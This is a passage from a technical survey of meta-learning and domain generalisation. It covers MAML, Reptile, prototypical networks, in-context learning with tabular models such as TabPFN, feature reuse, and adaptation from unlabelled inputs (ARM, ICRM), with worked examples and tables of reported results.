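Reptile has no query set. It is the same as ERM when it takes one inner step, but differs with more steps because each uses a different batch of examples from the same environment. Nichol and colleagues show that, for small steps, the average update of MAML, FOMAML and Reptile combines two directions. The first reduces the average loss, as ERM does. The second increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of one environment. When that product is positive, a step that improves the fit to one batch also improves the fit to the other, which is what adaptation from a small sample requires. The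 weight on the second direction, relative to the first, is twice as large in MAML as in FOMAML and four times as large in MAML as in Reptile.

### An example with two environments

Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its losses in two environments are $\theta^2$ and $3(\theta-4)^2$. The best values of $\theta$ are 0 and 4, respectively. The model takes one inner gradient step of size 0.1, with enough data to compute the gradient exactly.

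In the first environment, the gradient is $2\theta$, so the step moves $\theta$ to $0.8\,\theta$ and the loss becomes $0.64\,\theta^2$. In the second, the gradient is $6(\theta-4)$, so the step removes 60% of the distance to 4 and the loss becomes $0.48(\theta-4)^2$. ERM minimises the sum of the original losses, which gives $\theta = 3$. MAML minimises the sum of the adapted losses, which gives $\theta = 3.84/2.24 \approx 1.71$.

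| Method | Starting point | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3 | 12 | 6.24 |
| Reptile, two steps in training | 2.8 | 12.2 | 5.71 |
| FOMAML | 2.4 | 13.4 | 4.92 |
| MAML | 1.71 | 18.6 | 4.39 |

Of the four starting points, MAML's is the worst if the model never adapts and the best if it does. The second environment's loss is steep, so one step covers most of the distance to its optimum even from far away, but the first environment's loss is shallow, so the model has to start near that environment's optimum. After adaptation, the losses in the first and second environments are 5.76 and 0.48 from ERM's starting point, and 1.88 and 2.51 from MAML's.

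FOMAML stops at 2.4 no matter how long it trains, because the term it omits differs between the environments. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible. The bias has little harmful effect here, and apparently even less on miniImageNet.

MAML's advantage over ERM depends on the difference in curvature between the losses. If both losses had the same curvature, one step would shrink them by the same factor, and MAML and ERM would choose the same starting point. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) proves more generally, for linear regression, that MAML gains substantially only if some environments adapt much more slowly than others, and if the slow environments have similar solutions that lie far from those of the fast ones. In one of the paper's examples,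 where the slow environments have a fifth of the curvature of the fast ones, the excess risk after adaptation is about three times higher from ERM's starting point than from MAML's.

The benefit of a better starting point also depends on adaptation being short. Ten steps with exact gradients from ERM's starting point would reduce the total loss to 0.10, so the choice of starting point would hardly matter. But a few labelled examples don't give exact gradients, and extra steps increasingly fit noise in the sample.

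### Distances to class averages

Prototypical networks adapt by taking an average. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) train a network $f_\theta$ that turns each input into a feature vector. The prototype of class $k$ is the average vector of its labelled examples $S_k$,

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in S_k} f_\theta(x_i),$$

and the probability of each class falls with the squared distance to its prototype:

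$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f_\theta(x) - c_k\|^2)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\|f_\theta(x) - c_{j}\|^2)}.$$

The outer loop trains only the features. Adaptation needs no gradients or step size, and the result is a linear classifier on the features. On miniImageNet with five classes, Snell and colleagues reached 49.4% accuracy with one label per class and 68.2% with five, compared with MAML's 63.1% with five. However, they trained on episodes with 20 or 30 classes, which they found more effective than five-class episodes, so the adaptation rule may not explain the whole difference.

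A fixed rule of this kind handles some changes of environment automatically. If a new scanner adds the same vector to the features of every scan, the prototypes move by the same amount and the distances stay the same.

The rule can also handle the reversal in Colored MNIST. Suppose the features are shape and colour, each coded as $+1$ if it indicated label 1 in training and $-1$ otherwise. In the environment with 90% agreement, the average colour is $+0.8$ for label 1 and $-0.8$ for label 0. In the target these signs are reversed, while the averages for shape remain $+0.5$ and $-0.5$. With exact averages, a prototypical network would therefore classify by colour in the target, using the reversed association, and reach 90% accuracy. This would require features that still contain colour and enough labels to estimate the averages, but no reversal in training, because averaging works the same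 way in both directions.

### Labelled examples as input

A network can also take the support set as part of its input, so that adaptation happens within a single prediction and the weights stay fixed. Neural processes, which date from 2018, do this in a simple way. One network $h$ encodes each labelled example, and another network $g$ combines the average code with the new input:

$$f(x, S) = g\Big(x,\ \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_i)\Big).$$

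A transformer replaces the plain average with attention, which weights each labelled example according to the input whose label the model is predicting. Adapting to examples supplied as input is called in-context learning.

Tabular foundation models apply this approach to tables, such as patient records with one row per patient. They receive labelled rows and an unlabelled row, and predict the missing label. Each training episode draws a data-generating distribution, then draws a labelled table and a separate query row from that distribution (*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, 2026). According to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), a placeholder typically replaces the query's label. The best-known of these models, TabPFN, trains on synthetic tables from random causal models, which can supply an unlimited number of new environments.

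Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the current version, whose last step resembles a search for similar rows:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_{i} a_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y], \qquad a_i(x) \propto \exp\!\big(q(x)\cdot k(x_i)/\sqrt{D}\big).$$

Here $q(x)$ and $k(x_i)$ are learned vectors of length $D$ for the new row and the labelled row, and the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. The model averages several such sets of weights. Each labelled row adds weight to its own label, and rows that match the new row better add more.

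In-context learning has a useful Bayesian interpretation, which *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) explains. If $\varphi$ stands for the unknown rule in an environment, the ideal prediction averages over all possible rules, weighted by their probability given the support set:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \int p(y \mid x, \varphi)\, p(\varphi \mid S)\, d\varphi.$$

Training with log loss pushes the network towards this average, with the training environments as the prior. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in half the training environments and 10% of the time in the other half. If colour disagrees with the label on the first labelled image from a new environment, that environment is 90% likely to be of the second type. The chance that colour agrees on the next image is then $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$. A second such image reduces this chance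 to 11%, close to the 10% it would be if the environment were known to be of the second type.

Colored MNIST's training environments contain no such reversal, so the ideal learner's estimate never falls below 80%, whatever labels it sees in the target environment. A learner that gets its whole adaptation procedure from training can adapt much faster than a fixed rule in environments like those it was trained on, but it can also fail where the fixed rule would succeed.

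Language models acquire in-context learning without deliberately constructed episodes. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that any training text whose earlier parts help to predict later parts has the same effect as an episode: reading the text is the inner loop, and training on many texts is the outer loop. For example, a prompt with a few English words and their French translations leads the model to translate the next word. But the model may only be using the examples to recognise a task it already knows. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which models often answered correctly even when the example labels were random. Ignoring the labels is harmless for translation, but in a hospital where the scanner's mark has reversed its meaning, the labels are the only evidence of the reversal, and a model that ignores them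 will misinterpret the mark.

In-context learning is the approach widely used in practice in 2026. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes TabPFN as widely adopted in industry and academia, and Prior Labs counts more than three million downloads and 200 published applications. Competing models include TabICL and TabFM. MAML, FOMAML, Reptile and prototypical networks are now used mainly as baselines and as simple cases for theory. For example, *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (Wen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses MAML and Reptile to represent training with and without splitting each task's data. In their history of the field, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) observe that large general-purpose models increasingly reproduce behaviour that once required specially designed training.

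The success of tabular models does not directly show how well they adapt from five or ten labels. TabPFN-3's headline results are for tables with 10,000 to 100,000 labelled rows, and *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) notes that such models' performance depends heavily on the number of examples. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of labelled rows, so long inputs also require a lot of compute.

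### Fast learning or reused features

MAML can change every weight in a network during adaptation, but most of them may not need to change. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) distinguish two explanations for MAML's success. The first is rapid learning, in which a few gradient steps from the starting point change the features substantially. The second is feature reuse, in which the features already suit the new classes and only the last layer, which turns features into predictions, has to adapt. On miniImageNet, the last layer must change under either explanation, because the classes are numbered arbitrarily in each task.

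To test which explanation holds, they trained networks with MAML and then froze all layers except the last during adaptation. They also trained a variant called ANIL (almost no inner loop), which adapts only the last layer during training too. Another variant, NIL (no inner loop), discards the last layer after training and classifies new images by how similar their features are to those of the labelled images.

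| What adapts to the new classes | Accuracy, one label per class | Accuracy, five labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Last layer only, after MAML training | 46.3% | 61.0% |
| Last layer only, in training as well (ANIL) | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| No weights (NIL) | 48.0% | 62.2% |

Freezing the features lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one label per class and by 2.1 with five. Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after adaptation, on a scale where 1 means identical. The earlier layers scored above 0.9 and the last layer below 0.5. On this benchmark, then, MAML mainly learns good features, which raises the question of whether ordinary pretraining would learn them equally well.

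Raghu and colleagues concluded that the final classification layer still matters during training, because a network trained with NIL's similarity rule from the start reached only 38.3% accuracy with one label per class. The low accuracy may be due to that particular rule, since prototypical networks also lack a classification layer and reach 49.4%, using a different distance measure and larger episodes.

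Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) later challenged the idea that reuse is enough with *BOIL*, which reverses ANIL by freezing the last layer and adapting only the features. With five labels per class on miniImageNet, BOIL reached 66.5% accuracy, against 61.8% for MAML and 63.0% for ANIL. The gap was larger when the new classes came from a different dataset. After training on types of car and testing on miniImageNet, BOIL scored 44.5%, ANIL 35.4% and MAML 30.6%, where guessing would give 20%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suit BOIL, but report that it stays ahead when each method has its own best settings.

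*BOIL* attributes its improvement to changes in the features, and *Meta-ticket* (2022) likewise takes it as a sign that reusing features may not be the best approach for unfamiliar tasks. But ANIL, which keeps its features fixed during adaptation, also beat MAML in all eight cross-dataset comparisons with five labels per class. Part of BOIL's advantage may therefore come from adapting fewer parts of the network at once.

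How much MAML changes its features also depends on the benchmark. Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, generated regression problems from random networks whose earlier layers varied more than their last layer, so that reusing features could not be enough. On a scale where 0 means no change, MAML's features changed by about 0.36 during adaptation in one of these experiments, compared with about 0.1 on miniImageNet. MAML can evidently change its features when the training environments require it. Taking more inner steps, up to 32, did not change the features much more or reduce the error.

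Whether adapting the last layer is enough for a new hospital probably depends on what has changed. If the features already encode the scanner's mark and only its relation to illness is different, adapting the last layer can correct the prediction. If the existing features no longer pick out the disease in the new scanner's images, the earlier layers have to change, which usually takes more data.

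### Errors from a small support set

A few examples are compatible with many rules, and an adapted model may learn the wrong one. Finn and colleagues illustrate this with sine waves of different heights and phases, treating each wave as an environment. After ordinary training on all the waves together, a network adapted to five points of a new wave fitted those points but was badly wrong elsewhere. A network trained with MAML recovered the wave, even when all the points lay in one half of the range. Its initial weights were easy to adapt to wave-like functions, so five points were enough to choose among them.

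The linear model that Collins and colleagues use shows how overfitting depends on the number of features. Suppose the inputs have $d$ independent dimensions with equal variance $\rho$, and the labels contain no noise. One gradient step of size $\alpha$ on $K$ labelled examples multiplies the expected excess risk by

$$(1-\alpha\rho)^2 + \frac{d+1}{K}\,(\alpha\rho)^2.$$

The first term is the progress that an exact gradient would make, and the second is the error from estimating the gradient with $K$ examples. With 100 dimensions and five examples, a full step ($\alpha\rho = 1$) makes the excess risk about 20 times larger. The best step is about a twentieth of a full step and reduces the excess risk by only 5%. With four dimensions and the same five examples, the best step halves the excess risk. This is why it helps to learn a small set of relevant features first, as in the analysis by Saunshi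 and colleagues, or to penalise movement away from the starting point, as in the inner loop of Bai and colleagues.

Small samples can also make an unstable feature look reliable. Suppose that, in a version of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label half the time in the target, so it is useless, while shape is still right 75% of the time. A learner tries the shape rule and both colour rules on five labelled images and adopts the one with the most correct answers. A colour rule beats the shape rule in 23% of samples and ties with it in another 30%. If the learner adopts a colour rule, its accuracy in the target is 50% instead of the 75% it would get from shape.

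Real inputs contain many features besides colour that could appear to predict the label. Among 100 irrelevant features with two values each, about six will match all five labels in one direction or the other, whereas the shape rule matches all five only 24% of the time. The outer loop can reduce reliance on chance matches, because a model that follows one in the support set does badly on the query set. If training includes environments in which colour is useless, the model can learn to require more evidence before relying on colour.

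That protection depends on the support set being a representative sample of the target environment. Suppose a new hospital first labels scans from intensive care, where all the patients are ill and staff use the portable scanner, and from a screening clinic, where the patients are healthy and staff use a fixed one. The mark then predicts illness perfectly in the support set, even if it does not predict illness among the hospital's other patients. Labelling more scans from the same two places would not change this. Ordinary episodes do not prepare a model for a biased support set, because their support and query sets come from the same distribution.

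## Learning to adapt from unlabelled examples

One writer's "2" can look exactly like another writer's "a". A model that receives only the image must give both writers the same answer, so it is wrong for one of them. Removing unstable features does not help, because identical images stay identical whichever features the model uses. More characters from the same writer, even unlabelled, can let the model tell which one was meant, because they show how that writer forms a clear "2" and a clear "a". In an example from *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, a model misread a new writer's "a" as a "2" when it had only two unlabelled characters from that writer, but read it correctly with a batch of 50.

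### What the inputs have to reveal

A model that adapts to unlabelled inputs uses the target's input distribution, $P(X)$, to infer its input-label relation, $P(Y \mid X)$. This fails if the two vary independently between environments. Suppose two hospitals receive the same mix of scans, but radiologists at one diagnose a faint shadow as illness and those at the other do not. A model cannot infer from unlabelled scans, however many it has, which hospital they came from.

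Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, make the condition precise. Let $S$ be a set of unlabelled inputs from the same environment $E$ as the input $X$. The set can improve the prediction only if $I(S; Y \mid X) > 0$, where the conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much $S$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for a model that already has $X$. They prove that this requires two things:

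- $I(E; S \mid X) > 0$: the other inputs give information about the environment that $X$ alone does not.
- $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$: knowing the environment would improve the prediction from $X$.

The first condition fails if every scan has the hospital's name printed on it, because a model can then apply the right rule from a single scan. The second fails under covariate shift, where the relation between input and label is the same in every environment. The two conditions together are also sufficient if $S$ identifies the environment completely. They may not be sufficient otherwise. For example, a batch of scans might show which scanner a hospital uses, but the labels depend on which radiologist it employs.

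In a variant of Colored MNIST, unlabelled images are enough to identify the type of environment with high accuracy. As in the earlier example of in-context learning, colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in half the environments and 10% of the time in the other half. Without labels, a model can only check whether colour agrees with shape, which happens for 70% of images in the first type of environment and 30% in the second. Going by the majority of 25 unlabelled images identifies the type 98% of the time. Five labelled images do so 99% of the time, so the task takes about five times as many images without labels. This works only because shape has a stable relation to the label. If shape were pure noise, colour would agree with it half the time in both types of environment, and unlabelled images would be useless, while labelled ones would be as informative as before.

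### Marginal transfer learning

The first method to use this kind of information came from a problem in blood analysis. Flow cytometry measures several properties of each cell in a blood sample, and a pathologist then separates one type of cell from the rest. The distribution of cells differs between patients, so the same boundary does not work for all of them. Pathologists draw the boundary by looking at plots of the unlabelled cells, which suggests that the inputs contain most of the necessary information.

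Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, therefore train a predictor $f(P_X, x)$ that takes the environment's input distribution as a second input. In practice, a sample $\hat P_X$ stands in for the distribution. With $N$ training environments, they minimise

$$\frac{L_1(f) + \dots + L_N(f)}{N} + \lambda \|f\|^2,$$

where $L_i(f)$ is the average of $\ell(f(\hat P_i, x), y)$ over the labelled examples from environment $i$, and $\hat P_i$ is the sample of inputs from that environment. This is ERM on an enlarged input, plus a penalty on complicated functions. They also prove when this is enough. If $P(Y \mid X)$ is a fixed function of $P(X)$ across environments, the ideal $f$ does as well in almost every new environment as the best predictor for that environment, although it never receives a label from there.

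The method measures similarity with a product of two kernels, $k_P(P, P')\,k_X(x, x')$. A training example therefore influences a prediction strongly only if it resembles the new input and comes from an environment whose inputs are distributed like the target's. The method compares two environments by averaging a third kernel over all pairs of inputs, one from each environment. It would pool all the data if $k_P$ were always 1, but if $k_P$ were 0 for any two different environments, it would fit a separate model to each, and the training data would not inform predictions in a new one.

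Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between training loss and expected loss in a new environment. With Gaussian kernels and $n$ examples per environment, the bound shrinks roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

The first term comes from estimating each input distribution from a sample, and the second from having only $N$ environments to learn from. Collecting more cells from the same patients reduces only the first.

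Their synthetic test meets the condition exactly. The points in each environment fill an ellipse, and each point's label is the side of the long axis it lies on. The tilt of the ellipse varies between environments over a range of 90 degrees. Pooling did no better than guessing, even with 256 environments of 256 examples each. Marginal transfer learning clearly beat it and improved with more environments and more examples. Since every ellipse has the same centre, the average input is no help, and the method has to use the spread of the points.

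On real data, the inputs only partly determine the rule. Blanchard and colleagues predicted symptom scores from voice recordings of 42 people with Parkinson's disease, matched radio signals to satellites, and sorted the blood cells of 30 people. Their method beat pooling on all three problems, except in a few of the blood-cell settings. Pooling was the only baseline, so these tests give little evidence of how the method compares with invariance-based training.

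The same idea now appears in the theory of transformers. *Ghost in the Kernel* (Liu and Zhou, 2026) analyses in-context learning with a form of attention that needs less computation than standard attention. It treats in-context learning as learning a map from the distribution of the context to a predictor, and it makes the same assumptions as Blanchard and colleagues about how environments and examples are sampled.

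### Adaptive risk minimisation

Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM) brings this approach to deep networks by treating it as meta-learning. It has a prediction model $g$ with weights $\theta$, and an adaptation model $h$ with weights $\phi$. The adaptation model turns $K$ unlabelled inputs into adapted weights, and training minimises the loss after adaptation:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),\,y_k\big)\Big], \qquad \theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \dots, x_K;\, \phi).$$

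At each training step, the algorithm picks a training environment, draws $K$ labelled examples from it, adapts the model using only their inputs, and then uses their labels to compute the adapted model's loss. It then updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together. In the target environment, it adapts the model to a batch of inputs in the same way and predicts their labels. The algorithm doesn't need separate support and query sets, because the inner loop uses no labels and so cannot memorise them.

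*Adaptive Risk Minimization* tests three choices of $h$. In ARM-CML, which is a neural process without the labels, a context network turns each input into a vector, and the prediction model receives the average of these vectors alongside the input to classify.

ARM-BN adapts through batch normalisation, a layer that complicates many few-shot learning results by implicitly using target inputs. Networks normally train on batches that mix environments, and keep a running average of the mean and variance for later predictions. ARM-BN instead trains on batches from one environment at a time, and recomputes the mean and variance from the target's inputs. It adds no weights and changes about one line of a standard implementation.

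ARM-LL adapts by gradient descent, as MAML does, but uses a learned loss that needs no labels. A small loss network maps the model's output for each input to a number, and one gradient step on $\theta$ reduces the overall size of these numbers. The outer loop trains the loss network so that this step makes the predictions more accurate.

### How ARM performs

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* compares these methods on four image problems. FEMNIST contains handwritten digits and letters in 62 classes, and each writer is an environment. The models were trained on 262 writers and tested on 35 new ones. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C contain small photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog. For both, the models were trained on 56 corruptions and tested on 22 others, mostly of different types. Rotated MNIST tests adaptation to new environments less, because the same 14 rotations appear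 in training and testing. It is difficult because some rotations are rare in training. The two largest have 108 training images each, while the three smallest have 7,560 each.

The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment. It lists each ARM method after a control that adapts in the same way but was trained on batches from mixed environments.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
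|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% | 19.3% |
| Batch statistics from the target, ordinary training | 75.1% | 66.9% | 62.5% | 23.9% |
| ARM-BN | 82.8% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 27.7% |
| Context network, mixed batches | 78.2% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 19.6% |
| ARM-CML | 88.7% | 67.8% | 67.7% | 21.4% |
| Learned loss, mixed batches | 82.4% | 61.9% | 61.5% | 25.8% |
| ARM-LL | 87.2% | 69.6% | 66.9% | 27.1% |

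Every ARM method beats its control on every dataset, by between 1.3 and 19.9 percentage points. This is the best evidence that training on one environment at a time helps beyond what the network design and the extra inputs provide. Meta-training accounted for most of the gain over ERM on FEMNIST, where average accuracy was 80.1% with ERM, 81.1% with target batch statistics alone and 85.7% with ARM-BN. But on CIFAR-10-C, where the corresponding figures were 69.8%, 79.4% and 80.9%, most of the gain came from recomputing the statistics.

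Invariance-based methods did worse than ARM. On FEMNIST, DANN reached 66.5% for the worst writer and MMD 65.3%, better than ERM but well below ARM-BN. The worst-writer score comes from one person, who may have contributed as few as 140 characters, but the methods rank in the same order on the average over all 35 writers, where DANN reached 82.3%. On CIFAR-10-C, both methods scored below ERM in the worst environment, at 42.4% and 43.2%. One possible reason is that researchers had mostly developed them for four to six training environments, not dozens or hundreds. ARM also had the advantage of using a batch of target inputs, which DANN and MMD do not.

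ARM-CML and ARM-BN can also adapt when inputs arrive one at a time, because they can update their averages after each input without storing earlier ones. Although they were trained with batches of 50, they came close to their full accuracy after 10 images on Rotated MNIST and 25 on Tiny ImageNet-C.

### In-context risk minimisation

Averaging a writer's earlier characters can lose information, because if only one of 50 resembles the ambiguous character, it contributes little to the average. Gupta and colleagues propose in-context risk minimisation (ICRM), which avoids this by giving a transformer the earlier inputs individually. The transformer predicts each label $y_j$ from the current input $x_j$ and the context $C_j = (x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$, which contains unlabelled inputs from the same environment. The training loss is the sum of the losses at all positions in the sequence, so the model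 is trained on every context length from zero upwards.

Gupta and colleagues prove that with an empty context, the ideal ICRM predictor is the same as ERM's. Their three "zoom-in" theorems describe what happens as the context grows.

The first concerns long contexts from the training environments. It assumes that some function of the input and the context converges to the parameters that determine the label for that input in that environment. The loss then approaches that of a model that knows the environment:

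$$\lim_{t\to\infty} H(Y \mid X, C_t) = H(Y \mid X, E),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the label. This beats ERM whenever $I(Y; E \mid X) > 0$. But the assumption does most of the work, since it amounts to supposing that unlabelled inputs eventually reveal everything relevant about the environment.

The second theorem shows that even one context example helps, and that each additional one helps further. It assumes that the input depends on the environment, and that the label depends directly on both the input and the environment.

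The third theorem covers new environments. It assumes that the features within each class follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean and covariance depend on the environment. With enough unlabelled inputs, the learner can then identify the two classes as clusters, but not which label belongs to which cluster. It chooses the labelling that makes the target environment most similar to one of the training environments. Gupta and colleagues prove that some in-context learner predicts optimally in any target environment that is closer to a training environment than to any training environment with its two labels swapped. The target can be far from all the training environments as long as this condition holds. If the target is closer to a label-swapped environment, the same learner assigns the labels the wrong way round. The theorem does not show that ordinary training finds such a learner.

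ICRM also offers a different view of invariance. Gupta and colleagues consider labels that follow

$$y = \alpha x_1 + \beta \mu_2^e + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_2^e$ is the average of a second input, $x_2$, in environment $e$. A regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ generally gets $\alpha$ wrong if the two inputs are correlated. A regression that also receives the averages finds $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the same in every environment. The relation between input and label changes, but the relation between the label and the input together with its environment's average does not. Instead of removing features until the relation is stable, a learner can sometimes add information about the environment.

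Such a rule can still fail if something else changes. Suppose a blood test averages 10 in healthy patients and 14 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and every hospital's analyser adds its own constant. If half the patients in each training hospital are ill, the rule "ill if above the hospital's average" misclassifies only 2.3% of patients, whatever the constant. In a new hospital where 10% of patients are ill, the hospital's average is only 0.4 above the healthy average, so the rule wrongly labels 34% of healthy patients as ill. The full distribution of readings would still have two clusters, centred on the healthy and ill averages, so a model could learn to avoid this error, but only if the proportion of ill patients varied in training.

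### Gains that do not come from adaptation

Gupta and colleagues tested ICRM with different numbers of unlabelled target samples on FEMNIST, Rotated MNIST, Tiny ImageNet-C and Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset in which each hospital is an environment. They also trained a version called ICRM-Mix, whose contexts mix inputs from all the training environments, so it cannot learn what inputs from one environment have in common. The table gives average accuracy in the test environments.

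| Dataset | ERM | ICRM, no samples | ICRM, 25 samples | ICRM, 100 samples | ICRM-Mix, no samples | ICRM-Mix, 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

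The FEMNIST results appear to show adaptation. Without target samples, ICRM does about as well as ERM, as the theory predicts. With 25 samples, it gains 8.5 points, while the mixed version gains only 3.5. Accuracy for the worst writer rises from 59.8% to 69.3%. Almost all of the benefit comes from the first 25 samples.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, ICRM beats ERM by 23 points without any images from the new hospital, and adding them slightly lowers its accuracy. Mixing hospitals in training makes almost no difference. So the advantage comes neither from adapting to the new hospital nor from learning how hospitals differ. Tiny ImageNet-C follows the same pattern, with 6.5 points of ICRM's 7.4-point advantage already present at zero samples.

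Gupta and colleagues suggest that comparing images during training gives ICRM better features. The transformer alone does not explain the gain, since the same network trained without context scored 50.1% on Camelyon17, about what guessing would give. But this control is weak evidence, because the network may simply have trained badly. The theory does not account for the gap either, because under it the ideal predictors for ERM and for ICRM with no context are identical.

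The new hospital's images can still help other models. TENT, a method without meta-training, adjusts a trained network to make its predictions on the target inputs more confident. On Camelyon17, this raised accuracy from 67.9% with no samples to 89.4% with 100. On Tiny ImageNet-C, it reduced accuracy from 31.7% to about 2%, evidently because confidence is a poor substitute for labels when most of the model's initial predictions are wrong.

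The version of ARM with a context network also did worse than in its original tests. On Camelyon17, it scored 61.2% without target samples and 59.7% with 100, below ERM in both cases. On Tiny ImageNet-C, it scored 31.0%, just below ERM, whereas *Adaptive Risk Minimization* had found it about two points ahead. The two studies used different networks and tuning procedures, so ARM's advantage on corrupted images seems to depend on such choices. On FEMNIST, ARM still beat ERM, 84.6% to 79.3%, but its accuracy fell to 49.5% without any context. ICRM avoids this drop because it also trains on short contexts.

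### When knowing the environment does not help

The two conditions that Müller and colleagues identify can be tested before building an adaptive model. They train one model to predict the environment from a single input and another to predict it from a set of inputs. If the second is no better, unlabelled samples add nothing. They then train a model to predict the label from the input and the true environment. If this does not beat the ordinary model, even perfect knowledge of the environment would not help.

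Both conditions hold in a toy problem with five environments, where the label rises with the input within each environment but falls with it in the pooled data. A model given a set of unlabelled inputs did better than one without, including in environments not used in training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. It does not meet the first condition, because one image is enough to recognise the style. Office-Home does not meet the second, because knowing the style does not help to recognise the object. The unlabelled set did not improve accuracy on either dataset. Both datasets are part of DomainBed, where ARM has no clear advantage over ERM.

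The tests are only as reliable as the models used to run them. A model that is too simple, or trained on too little data, may fail to use information that is present. It may also benefit from the environment only because it cannot learn the full relation between input and label.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, calculate how large the benefit can be. Let $M$ be any information about the environment, such as a set of unlabelled inputs. Let $f_{\text{pool}}(X)$ be the best predictor without it, $f_M(X, M)$ the best predictor with it, and $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_M$ their error rates. If $\gamma$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels given $X$ and $M$, then

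$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_M\}\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{pool}} - R_M \;\le\; P(f_{\text{pool}} \neq f_M).$$

The information helps to the extent that it changes the prediction in cases where it also makes the right answer fairly certain. Suppose 10% of characters are ambiguous, half the writers mean "2" by them and the other half mean "a", and a sample of the writer's characters raises the probability of the correct reading to 90%. The two predictors disagree on 5% of characters, where $\gamma$ is 0.8, so the gain is between 4 and 5 points. The exact gain is 4 points, because the error rate on ambiguous characters falls from 50% to 10%.

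They also derive a minimum gain for a class of problems. If $\gamma$ is never below some value, and the best predictions for the same input under two randomly chosen values of $M$ differ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the gain is at least $\varepsilon/2$ times that value. In the handwriting example, this guarantees a gain of 2 points. If a single classifier is best in every environment, the gain is zero.

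A small model may benefit even then, if it can't represent that single classifier well. Zhu and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears as models become more expressive, and find the same pattern on PACS. Adding a short description of the image style to features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, raised accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with a small version of the network, but only from 96.1% to 96.3% with a large one. Some of the gains on corrupted images probably also come from the model's limited capacity, since blur doesn't change the correct label and is often visible in a single image.

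The main test with unlabelled samples uses Amazon reviews, where the same words may go with four stars from one customer and five from another. The model predicted a review's rating after reading 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. For 1,334 new reviewers, this raised average accuracy from 72.2% with ERM to 73.4%. The improvement is small and uncertain, since ERM's average has a margin of about 1.1 points either way. Writing style apparently gives only a weak clue to how generously someone rates.

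Direct information about the environment can be much more useful. When Zhu and colleagues predicted how individual annotators would rate the sentiment of a sentence, adding a demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. The size of this increase is a reason for some caution, because a detailed profile may identify an individual whose habits the model has already learned.

### Recognising an unfamiliar environment

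Unlabelled samples can also help detect when a model's predictions are unreliable. Müller and colleagues train a network that summarises a set of inputs as a vector, then measure how far the target environment's vector is from its nearest neighbours among the vectors from training environments. If the distance exceeds a threshold set on held-out training data, they treat the environment as new and switch to an invariant predictor.

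They tested this on Colored MNIST, with an invariant predictor supplied in advance:

| Method | Training environments | Target environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on a set of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on a single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching between the two models keeps nearly all of the ordinary model's accuracy in familiar environments and all of the invariant model's accuracy in the target environment. Switching requires a set of images because a single red "7" could come from any of the three environments, while an unusual proportion of red sevens indicates the target.

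The same measure works when there is no good model to switch to. Müller and colleagues trained a model to predict bicycle rentals from the weather in spring, summer and autumn. In winter, its squared error rose from 2.1 to 5.7, only slightly below the 6.1 of a model that didn't use the unlabelled set. But the set's summary vector perfectly separated winter from the other seasons, so the model could at least have withheld its winter predictions.

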